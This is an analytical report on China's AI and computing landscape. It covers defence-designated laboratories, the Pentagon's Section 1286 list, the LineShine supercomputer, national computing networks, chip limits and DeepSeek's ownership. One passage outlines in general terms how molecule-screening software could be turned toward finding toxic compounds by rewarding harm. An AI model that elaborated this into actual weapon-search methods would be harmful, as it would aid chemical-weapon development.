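The Chinese government officially designates some of its laboratories as defence laboratories. These are usually state key laboratories, and they exist to serve the PLA and the arms industry. An outsider can establish such a laboratory's military connection from the designation alone, without a leaked contract.

*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) found nearly 1,800 articles, published between January 2019 and July 2025, that American scientists wrote with researchers at 45 designated laboratories. Stoff, Sava and Eads work with the Center for Research Security & Integrity, a US non-profit that wants tighter limits on such collaboration. About a third of the articles involved three laboratories that develop materials for military aerospace. Several of the 45 belong to factories that design and make weapons, or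 are partners of the state companies that do.

The laboratories can be hard to recognise because most of them leave the word "defence" out of their official English names. An American chemist who checks a partner's website in English might see nothing unusual. Stoff and colleagues argue that a basic search would still have exposed many of them.

They also found 313 articles that acknowledged US federal funding, and they connect these with at least $943.5 million in American grants, which went to the American side. That is about $3 million per article, far more than most papers cost, so the total probably includes whole grants that also paid for much other research. The amount that supported work with the defence laboratories must be smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the published papers.

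The official label covers only a small part of China's military research. Over almost the same period, Stoff counted roughly 27,000 articles that Americans wrote with Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defence research, about 15 times as many. Stoff concedes that distinguishing designated laboratories from others that do defence work may be a "semantic exercise" in practice. Under military-civil fusion, a university department with no special title can do the same research as a designated laboratory. The government's criteria for awarding the label are also unclear.

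Qiyuan doesn't look like a designated defence laboratory. It is a separate institution and far larger than a typical key laboratory. Its admission notices don't use a defence title, even though they are in Chinese, where one would be more likely to appear.

Stoff proposed that America's allies avoid, by default, any Chinese institution that is directly part of the military, belongs to a state arms company or has an official defence designation. On the public evidence, Qiyuan may meet none of these criteria, even though a general has run it. A rule based on formal status is easy to apply and catches the clearest cases, but it can miss an institution whose tie to the military is its director.

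### The Section 1286 list

The US Defense Department keeps its own list of foreign institutions that it connects with "problematic activity" threatening American security. The list is named after a section of the defence policy act for 2019. It has grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Kharon, an American company that sells data on sanctions and security risks.

At first the Pentagon mainly listed a few PLA academies and institutions with obvious ties to the arms industry, such as the "Seven Sons" universities. It then added dozens of military academies and defence laboratories, and later civilian universities. Recent additions include Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University.

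Since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund basic research that involves a listed institution. The ban covers grants, contracts and other assistance to universities, and applies to every employee of a university that receives the money. It also rules out equipment from listed institutions. The Pentagon has warned researchers that working with anyone from a listed institution could hurt their chances of federal funding. An American professor might therefore drop a Chinese co-author from an unrelated project. The list doesn't stop anyone from selling goods to the institutions on it, whereas the Entity List can block sales to Peng Cheng.

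A listing shows that the Pentagon judged an institution's ties to be a problem, but not what grade of evidence it relied on. The evidence differs a lot, even between universities listed at the same time. Kharon documents military work at Shanghai Jiao Tong, reporting that a national laboratory inside its materials school took part in research on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, and that at least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality research and products. For Fudan, Kharon points to a microelectronics school that names military-civil fusion among its guiding goals, and to a partner company, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, whose customers include the PLA. The company's sales are well documented but are only indirect evidence about the university.

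Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior US Commerce Department official, told Kharon that agencies tend to use a new power of this kind on the easiest targets first and then apply it more widely. If she is right, the earliest listings are probably the most reliable evidence of military work, and recent ones need more checking. Institutions not on the list also need checking, since the Pentagon may not have reached them yet.

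China's Ministry of Commerce objects that the United States is "generalizing the concept of national security" and turning scientific cooperation into a weapon. The objection has some merit when the Pentagon lists a whole university. Shanghai Jiao Tong has doctors and mathematicians as well as missile engineers, and the funding ban applies equally to all of them. Listing departments and laboratories instead would be fairer, and foreign scientists would learn more from it about the actual risk.

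The Pentagon could answer that it is only deciding how to spend its own research money, and that military-civil fusion makes finer distinctions difficult. Beijing could weaken the case for broad lists by publishing which laboratories do military work. For Qiyuan, it could start by explaining why a major general was in charge and whether the PLA has any claim on the models his staff trained.

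## Shenzhen's supercomputer and the national computing network: who gets access

A Chinese laboratory that needs more computing power than it owns can ask a national supercomputing centre for time, or rent capacity through one of the networks the state is building to share AI computers. Shenzhen is important to both routes. Its supercomputing centre runs LineShine, which leads the public world ranking of supercomputers. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the centre co-founded, hosts a platform that monitors most of China's AI computing capacity.

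### LineShine

LineShine (灵晟) entered the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflop/s. It was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017, and it displaced El Capitan in the United States, which reached 1.809 exaflop/s. LineShine kept the lead in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten. It draws 42.2 megawatts, according to its TOP500 entry.

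These speeds come from Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The list covers only machines that their owners enter, and many big company clusters are missing. Jimmy Goodrich, who also studied the Central Science and Technology Commission, said LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the largest cloud companies entered theirs (The Express Tribune, 2026).

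LineShine has no graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which do the heavy arithmetic in most of the fastest supercomputers and nearly all AI clusters. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes 22,680 nodes, each with two Chinese LX2 processors. Each processor has 304 cores with built-in units for multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates AI and much of scientific computing. Dongarra does not say who makes the chip or by what manufacturing process. The chief designer is Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University who also directs the supercomputing centre. She argues that ordinary processors and GPUs coordinate poorly and that her design avoids this bottleneck, according to *重磅登顶全球 TOP500* (2026), an announcement by Guangdong's high-performance computing society (广东省高性能计算学会).

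At half precision, which matters more for AI, LineShine has a theoretical peak of about 11 exaflop/s. It reached 7.92 exaflop/s on a mixed-precision test and came fourth. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* links this result to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision chips. LineShine is therefore outstanding for simulation and good, but less exceptional, for training large models. Dongarra mentions that scientists have already used it to forecast climate, simulate airflow around a complete aircraft, and train billion-parameter models of the forces between atoms.

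### Screening ten trillion compounds

One project on LineShine searched 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours, using 20,480 nodes, or about 90 per cent of the machine. That is roughly 123 million compounds a second, too many to simulate each one in detail, so a fast AI model must have assessed nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning steered the search towards promising kinds of molecule, and slower physical simulations periodically corrected the AI model. The team also restricted the AI to established types of chemical reaction, so that chemists should be able to make whatever it proposed.

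This method can be used outside medicine. The software looks for molecules that score well, and the user decides what counts as a good score. A drug developer would reward molecules that act on a protein involved in a disease, and penalise those likely to harm the patient. Someone looking for a chemical weapon could use the same software to reward harm instead. The restriction to known reactions would help that person too, because the poisons on the resulting list would be easier to make. Predictions of toxicity are often wrong, and the person would still need ingredients, a laboratory and a way to deliver the poison. But drug companies want the software because it saves a great deal of trial and error, and it would do the same for someone seeking a weapon.

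The centre's staff could hardly overlook a job that fills nine-tenths of the machine, but they could more easily miss a smaller one. At the same rate, 200 nodes could search about 100 billion compounds in 22.6 hours. An administrator who saw only the label "drug discovery" would learn almost nothing about the risk, because someone would have to read the scoring rule to judge it.

Dongarra does not explain how the centre chooses its users or what they pay, and does not mention any weapons work. Fourteen entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, used LineShine, so many groups evidently get time on it. The aircraft simulations would interest military as well as civilian designers, but that is only weak evidence of a military link.

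### How long a large training run would take

A rough estimate of training time needs only three numbers:

training time = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

At half precision, LineShine would take about 26 days to train a model that needs 10^25 operations, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. This assumes 40 per cent utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the computer achieves in practice. The calculation is 10^25 ÷ (11 × 10^18 × 0.4), or about 2.3 million seconds.

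The table compares this with Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II, which Huawei puts at about 1,000 petaflop/s, and with the planned Cloud Brain III. The last row is a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. American companies had clusters of roughly that size by the end of 2024.

| Machine | Peak at half precision (exaflop/s) | Days for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | 1 | 289 |
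| LineShine | 11 | 26 |
| Cloud Brain III, if completed | 16 | 18 |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100s | about 100 | about 3 |

A state laboratory with LineShine to itself could train a large model in about a month. It could not easily match the leading companies' newest models, which probably took well over ten times as many operations to train. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy LineShine for almost nine months.

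The 26-day estimate depends heavily on numerical precision. Using LineShine's 64-bit peak of 2.7 exaflop/s in the formula would give 106 days. The 40 per cent figure is also a guess, because no large language model is known to have been trained on LineShine. At 20 per cent, the run would take 53 days.

Memory can also slow training. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16,000 gigabytes during training to hold its weights and the values used to update them. LineShine has about 1.5 million gigabytes of fast memory in total but only 32 gigabytes per processor, so the software would have to split each copy of the model across at least 500 processors and keep them all exchanging data.

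Parts also break. LineShine has 45,360 processors, and if each failed on average once every five years, one would fail about every hour. The software would then have to restart from its last saved copy or continue without the failed processor.

Sharing the machine could easily matter more than any of these. The run would take 26 days only if it had the whole machine, which would leave other users, such as climate scientists and chemists, waiting almost a month. With a quarter of the machine, it would take about 105 days.

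### Several networks with similar names

The other option is to borrow capacity from many centres. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to build data centres in western provinces, where land and renewable electricity are cheap, for customers in the crowded east. The National Integrated Computing Power Network, which grew out of this programme, is the general plan for connecting the country's data centres, with eight regional hubs and ten large clusters.

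Peng Cheng leads China Computing Net. *China Computing NET*, an article in a Chinese journal, describes the network's aims as connecting different kinds of computer, managing them together and serving both "strategic national tasks" and the public. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, wants computing power to be as convenient to use as electricity.

The science ministry has guided a separate network for supercomputing centres. The industry ministry is developing what it calls an Internet of Compute, and China's three big telecom operators run trial networks of their own. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告*, a report by the industry ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), compares the result to "strips" that each follow one industry and "blocks" that each cover one region. CAICT wants to join them up, as does the ministry, whose action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*,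 aims to connect the country's public computing capacity under common standards by 2028.

### How a job reaches a distant centre

CAICT describes four steps for running a job. The platform first identifies the job's type, the performance it needs, where its data are and where the user wants it to run. It then looks for a suitable centre in a register that lists each centre's location, computing capacity, storage and network connection. Next, the network carries the program and its data to that centre. Finally, the centre runs the job, reports progress and sends back the result.

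The comparison with electricity fails at the third step, as CAICT itself notes. Customers of a computing network have to send their data to the computing center, while a power grid only delivers electricity to them. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a scan can mostly handle the privacy problem with a contract and encryption, but a custodian with a secret model would be sending the model's weights to a center that someone else runs.

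Different chips make the matching harder, because a program written for Huawei's Ascend processors will not normally run on another maker's chip without changes. China Daily (2024) reported that the science ministry's network handles this by packaging applications in advance and describing all hardware in a standard way, so users need not know which chip they get. This works for common applications. Connecting different kinds of chips remains difficult in general, according to the news site 环球网. A laboratory with unusual software would probably have to adapt it for each kind of chip or wait for the right one.

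These networks mostly send a whole job to one centre. Splitting a single training run between centres is much harder, because the processors have to combine their corrections to the model at every step and the links between clusters are slow. In the test hardware for *Poseidon* (2026), a system for planning such runs, data moved at 1,400 gigabits a second inside a machine, 200 between machines in a cluster and 75 between clusters. Sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model over one 75-gigabit link would take about three and a half minutes, and a run has many thousands of steps. Engineers can use many links at once and exchange data less often, but CAICT says training across centres is still at the stage of short-distance trials.

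Researchers have made some progress in combining chips from different makers. *HetCCL* (2026) is software that lets processors from Nvidia and three other makers exchange data directly. It reached more than 97 per cent of the performance of a single-maker cluster when the processors collected data from one another, but only a little over 70 per cent when they also had to add the data together, which training does constantly. The team tested it on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

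Each large training run in China still tends to happen at a single site. Even China Telecom, which runs one of the trial networks, trained its TeleChat models on up to 8,000 Ascend processors at its Shanghai centre, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

### How much capacity the networks really connect

A platform at Peng Cheng monitors 1,370 exaflop/s of AI computing capacity, about 72 per cent of China's total, according to Wang and Wu (2026) in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, published by People's Daily. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) described the platform in August as "connected to" about 70 per cent. Deng Qing, who runs the network's partnerships at Peng Cheng, called the monitoring system the network's "eyes" and a prerequisite for scheduling,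 so being connected doesn't by itself mean that the platform can send work to a computer or that anyone has the right to use it.

The amounts that users can look up or rent are much smaller.

| Network | Who leads it | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| National monitoring platform | Central departments, with Peng Cheng | 1,370 exaflop/s monitored |
| Internet of Compute | Industry ministry and CAICT | 117 exaflop/s registered, from 136 providers |
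| Telecom trial networks | China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | More than 60 exaflop/s |
| Supercomputing network | Science ministry | More than 200,000 GPUs |
| China Computing Net | Peng Cheng | No known national total |

The 117 exaflop/s in the industry ministry's register was about 7 per cent of the national total at the end of 2025, which was 1,590 exaflop/s according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). CAICT counts more than 7,000 owners of computing power in China, so 136 providers is a small start. In January 2026, CAICT concluded that China still had no nationwide service that could find and schedule this capacity.

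Usage figures support CAICT's view. The telecom trial networks had served more than 7 million users by then but had supplied only about 16 million card-hours, so most users must have run small jobs. A card-hour is one AI processor working for an hour, and a single cluster of 10,000 processors could supply that total in 67 days. China had 42 clusters of about this size at the end of 2025, according to CNBayArea.

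Only scattered information is available on China Computing Net. A data centre near Chengdu told Xinhua that it had put about 10,000 petaflop/s on the network's western platform, according to 贵阳日报 (2026), a Guiyang newspaper. On paper, that is about nine-tenths of LineShine's capacity at half precision.

The supercomputing network has the most impressive hardware. The Henan government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that it offers more than 3 million ordinary processor cores as well as the GPUs, and that universities and small companies can use them. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon finished a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors at the network's main site in Zhengzhou. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, told the China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026) it was regrettable that no large model could yet run on all 100,000. Chinese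 developers had completed training runs on about 10,000. In the meantime, the cluster serves more than 400 models to users.

### Who pays and who goes first

The best-known figure for the network's cost comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (9 June 2026). Unnamed people told Bloomberg the government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The same people cautioned that the plan was at an early stage, and no published text of it is known.

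*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) traces that figure to January 2025, when officials presenting guidelines on data infrastructure forecast about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years.

The closest thing to a first-hand figure for 2026 is twice as large, at 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion). Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, told a press conference on 31 July that computing networks should attract that much new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that Jiang expected most of it to come from enterprises.

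Jiang and Bloomberg's sources may both be right. Bloomberg's figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which Jiang's total probably includes. "Enterprises" can also mean state-owned ones like China Mobile, which might invest money the government has borrowed. Even 4 trillion yuan is only about $118 billion a year, less than a sixth of the $760 billion Trivium China expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. Building costs are lower in China, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

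Users pay for the computing time they rent, often at a reduced price. In 2024 the supercomputing network charged 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable commercial services, China Daily reported. Cities also issue computing vouchers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to 廉 (2026).

Officials mostly describe priority in terms of how long a job can wait. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a group that writes standards for the network, told Wang and Wu that remote surgery should have the equivalent of an ambulance lane, while film rendering and training large models could wait in line. That makes technical sense, since a training run loses little from starting an hour late, but it doesn't settle what happens when a state laboratory and a company both want the same 10,000 processors for three months. Another network manager mentioned urgency, budgets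 and chip type as factors, which leaves wide discretion to whoever makes the decision. Beijing could presumably put a national project first, and the aims of China Computing Net suggest it would, but there is no known published rule for doing so.

Some suppliers would rather the state left these choices to customers. Fang Lei, whose company sells computing power, told the China Securities Journal that users should decide how to combine capacity from different providers because they care most about cost. Fang thinks the state should supply the connections and let companies compete. Such a market would suit most researchers but give the government less say over who trains which models.

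### The limit set by Chinese chips

Money and chip supply are both constraints. Tencent's investment grew by 3 per cent in 2025, less than the company had planned, and its president blamed the supply of GPUs. In *Forum*, a collection of comments on the five-year plan, Schaefer argues that US export controls are a reason for the national network, because a country that can't buy enough chips has to make full use of the ones it has.

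Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's Ascend 950 has roughly half the speed of an Nvidia H100. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI warns that the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software gets less out of each chip.

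The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make little of it so far, so Huawei has relied on foreign memory bought before the controls tightened or smuggled in. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times the domestic supply in 2028 would raise that share only to about 11 per cent. By then, the slower chips would limit Huawei more than memory would, since its manufacturer can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

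These limits apply much more to China as a whole than to any one state project. An H100 performs about 1 petaflop/s at half precision, so a completed Cloud Brain III would need the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s, or about 2 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. LineShine's fast memory would be enough for roughly 10,000 of Huawei's best chips. Beijing could equip one laboratory very well, at the expense of companies that are already short of chips. For now, it could not equip several laboratories to compete with the largest American companies.

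### Owning a machine, borrowing time and refusing users

Peng Cheng owns the Cloud Brain, so it can decide who enters the building, disconnect the machine from outside networks and stop other people's jobs. A laboratory that gets time on LineShine or through a network has none of these powers. It is entitled to a set number of hours, and may have to make room for a more important user. This is enough for training a model that the laboratory intends to publish. If the model were secret, the machine's operators would pose the same risk as Huawei's engineers would at Peng Cheng, unless the laboratory had exclusive control of part of the machine.

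Borrowed computing time may be more acceptable for training a model than for running it. Training ends after some weeks, and the custodian can then move the weights back to its own systems and try to make sure no copies remain. A model in daily use has to stay on the borrowed machine for as long as people need it.

The networks may make turning away a dangerous user less effective. LineShine's managers can reject a suspicious search for toxic compounds, but the applicant can then try other centres, and a platform that matches jobs to spare capacity makes the next one easier to find. The networks also make it easier to run large open models such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro. With a city's vouchers, a very small company might be able to rent enough memory to run one for an afternoon.

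The networks could also help with supervision. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a construction plan for the industry ministry's network, provides for a system that collects information from computing centres, scheduling platforms and applications in real time. This system might let centres share warnings about a user, or show regulators that somebody had started a very large training run. It would be less able to detect a dangerous use of an ordinary model.

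## DeepSeek: a leading developer outside the state laboratories

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, develops large language models and publishes their weights. It became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American models of the time and, by the company's account, had cost far less to train. A hedge fund paid for its work, and DeepSeek took no outside capital until 2026. DeepSeek is therefore a good test of whether the Chinese government needs its own laboratory to control a frontier model.

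### More than 6,000 registered models

Since 2023, developers have had to file AI models meant for the Chinese public with regulators before launching them. In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian used more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, to work out who builds models in China. One set covers generative AI services, including new models and new uses of someone else's model. The other covers particular functions, such as generating video or speech, and Qian used it to compare the leading companies' strategies.

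Private companies have dominated both the development and use of models since 2023. State bodies have become more active, but they mostly build infrastructure and specialised applications. The computer maker Inspur has seven models in the registry, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Tongji University's civil engineering college built a model called CivilGPT. Public hospitals have introduced five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer service assistants. Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the minority of state bodies that build general-purpose models.

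These counts of names are a poor measure of ability. All of DeepSeek's models share a single entry, so CivilGPT counts for as much as all of them together. Many cities also pay developers 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing, which probably encourages some filings of little technical interest.

The registry also leaves out internal company systems and unpublished research, including military research, so a secret frontier model at Qiyuan would not appear in it. But training one would probably occupy even the LineShine supercomputer for most of a year, so a secret state model at the frontier is unlikely.

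### State and company models at the end of 2026

China's best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines scores from several tests. When the model came out, the programmer Simon Willison reported that it had scored 55 on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58) but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53). An earlier version had come third on the index, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing against Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources".

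The strongest state-laboratory model is probably the large version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Preview. It has no known score on the same index, so nobody can estimate the gap in months. It is probably behind, since its predecessor was clearly worse at programming than the leading American models of the time. Peng Cheng's own general-purpose model is even older. A state laboratory may well lead on some specialised scientific tasks, but on the public evidence none has a frontier general-purpose model.

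Companies can also get chips more easily than state laboratories can. Chinese practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips or similar foreign hardware, which they use through partners abroad. A company that plans to publish its model anyway can tolerate having the weights in a foreign data centre. A state laboratory would have to send the weights there even if it wanted to keep the model secret, and the operator might not want a customer on the US Entity List, such as Peng Cheng.

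### Origins in a hedge fund

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and spent years developing automated trading strategies with friends he met there, according to *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025). The group then built High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models. It was managing 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2021 and had invested more than 1 billion yuan in two computing clusters, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in 2023 and may have invested another 3 billion yuan in it at the start.

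A private fund supplied DeepSeek's money and its first computers. The company turned to outside investors in 2026 because it wanted more computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). During the four months of DeepSeek's second fundraising round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan.

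### Official recognition and limits on travel

The government had noticed Liang's companies well before R1. The science ministry named a High-Flyer company a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. This title can bring tax breaks, funding and other help, but it is very common. Zhejiang province alone had 8,463 certified companies in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation. DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was also one of 30 main drafters of a national standard on automated decisions that use personal information. Officials evidently thought the company competent, but neither the title nor the drafting role suggests that they were directing its research.

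The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* credits two decades of local industrial policy for the success of DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou companies. Its specific examples, such as rent subsidies in a game developer's home district and a start-up scheme that supported the robot maker Unitree, involve the other companies. DeepSeek may have received subsidies too, since Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for some foundation models, but the article doesn't identify any.

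In January 2025 Liang attended a meeting of experts with Premier Li Qiang, and the following month was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping. In March the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because High-Flyer was holding their passports. It also reported that the Zhejiang government was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

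Even if the passport report is right, it is unclear whether officials ordered the measure or the company decided on it independently. Either way, keeping engineers in the country helps protect the knowledge of how to build the next model, which publishing the current model's weights doesn't reveal.

### The size of the state's stake

Graylin and colleagues described DeepSeek in August 2026 as "partially state-owned" but did not say how large the state's stake was. That stake can be estimated from company registration records and press reports.

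DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round, in June 2026. Many people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round, but Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The national AI industry investment fund contributed about 1 billion yuan for a stake of about 0.28 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

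The second round, in October, raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions took part. State-owned investors contributed 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to a summary of that article on the Chinese technology site 智东西.

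The 27 per cent is easy to misread as a share of DeepSeek. The state's share of the company is much smaller:

27% × (105.5 ÷ 615.5) + 0.28% × (1,645 ÷ 1,992) ≈ 4.63% + 0.23% ≈ 4.9%

State investors bought the first part in the second round. The second part is the national fund's original stake, which was diluted when the new investors joined and DeepSeek increased its registered capital from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan.

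The registration records support this estimate. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 outside investors in the partnership that holds most of the new money. China Mobile, Citic Securities, China Telecom, and funds linked to the insurer China Life, the investment bank CICC and the chipmaker SMIC together account for 26.5 per cent of it. Adding the 1 billion yuan that the national fund reportedly invested separately brings the total to about 27 per cent. Several of these companies also have private shareholders, so the state's economic interest in DeepSeek is probably somewhat below 4.9 per cent.

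### Who can vote

State investors have even less say than their stake suggests, because most of them have no votes. Apart from the national fund, outside investors in both rounds invested through partnerships managed by a company Liang controls. 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that these investors share in the profits but gave up their voting rights. First-round investors also promised to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

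| Holder | Approximate share of DeepSeek | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly and indirectly | 67.4% | Liang |
| Second-round partnership | 17.3% | Liang's management company |
| First-round partnership | 7.0% | Liang's management company |
| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund, presumably |
| Others | 7.9% | Not known |

Liang's figure comes from IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The shares of the first-round partnership and the national fund are estimates that allow for the new capital. Liang can probably cast about nine-tenths of the votes. His own 67.4 per cent is alone just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires to change a company's articles or merge it with another.

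杨 reports that DeepSeek gave investors few documents and turned down nearly all their requests for better terms, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a partnership. Beijing would hardly have accepted these terms if it had wanted to use the fundraising to take control of DeepSeek. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but that companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

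A small stake can give an investor large powers if it comes with a special right. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. DeepSeek is not known to have granted such a right, though a private agreement could contain one. The company is preparing to list in Shanghai, and its prospectus would probably have to disclose any such agreement. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) mentions market reports that DeepSeek planned to apply by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

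### The alleged tie to Zhejiang Lab

Brazil argues that DeepSeek is "deeply woven" into China's national AI ecosystem, partly because of Zhejiang Lab. DeepSeek and the laboratory are both in Hangzhou and have links to the Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a development zone that local and national authorities support. In 2017 the science ministry called the laboratory the "core soul" of the corridor. The laboratory helps fund and organise independent AI work in Zhejiang province.

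The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also connected DeepSeek with Zhejiang Lab in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's main accusations were that DeepSeek exposed Americans' data to China through systems linked to China Mobile, copied from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips. DeepSeek says it did not use smuggled chips. In response to concerns about DeepSeek's handling of data, China's foreign ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally.

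A shared development zone would matter for custody if the laboratory had used it to give DeepSeek money, computing time or staff, but Brazil doesn't document any of these. Neither the laboratory nor Alibaba, one of its founders, is among the 31 outside investors in DeepSeek's second round, although some of those investors are funds whose backers are harder to trace. High-Flyer had its own computers and proposed to lend computing time to outside research teams. Brazil does not name anyone who worked for both DeepSeek and the laboratory.

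The public evidence linking DeepSeek to the laboratory is so far mostly that they are in the same city. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which co-founded the laboratory, but thousands of other engineers in the city studied there too. Premier Li Qiang visited the laboratory shortly before he met Liang, but that is evidence of the premier's interests and only very weak evidence of a link to DeepSeek. One version of the laboratory's GeoGPT is built on a DeepSeek model, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and do the same. The two may have a working relationship that neither has made public.

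Rumours of a tie to the Chinese Academy of Sciences are even weaker. They began when internet users noticed that DeepSeek's Beijing office was on the same street as one of the academy's institutes, and the Jamestown Foundation found no evidence for the rumours.

### Allegations of military help

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official alleged that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

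Procurement records could be the strongest evidence, depending on what the PLA was buying. A military office can download DeepSeek's weights and hire another company to install them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The procurement notice would then mention DeepSeek but prove only that the PLA used the model. A contract for DeepSeek's engineers to do the work would support the official's claim, but the US government has not published one.

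John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and that the Chinese military later used those models. He conceded that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave this help. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for military purposes and would be foolish to depend on American technology.

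Brazil adds that Liang's teacher at Zhejiang University, Xiang Zhiyu, has worked on drone swarms and on vehicles that can cross battlefields without satellite navigation. In 2011, Liang and Xiang published a paper together on tracking targets with a camera. This is very weak evidence about what DeepSeek does now, because it relies on inference from dual-use research, most of it Xiang's.

### Control without holding the weights

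Beijing's strongest powers over DeepSeek don't depend on owning shares in it. Regulators can refuse to register a model, which keeps it from the Chinese public. The stock market authorities can delay or block the listing. Officials can make it harder for the company to buy foreign chips, and they can decide whether to hire it for public work. Graylin and colleagues think DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support, which gives Liang a reason to cooperate before anyone orders him to.

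The government could also demand a copy of an unpublished model. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a founder with nine-tenths of the votes would find it hard to refuse. But officials would first have to know that the model existed and was worth asking for. Until then, DeepSeek would be its custodian, and a thief would only have to get past the company's security. A state laboratory's supervisors would at least have a routine way to find out what models it had trained.

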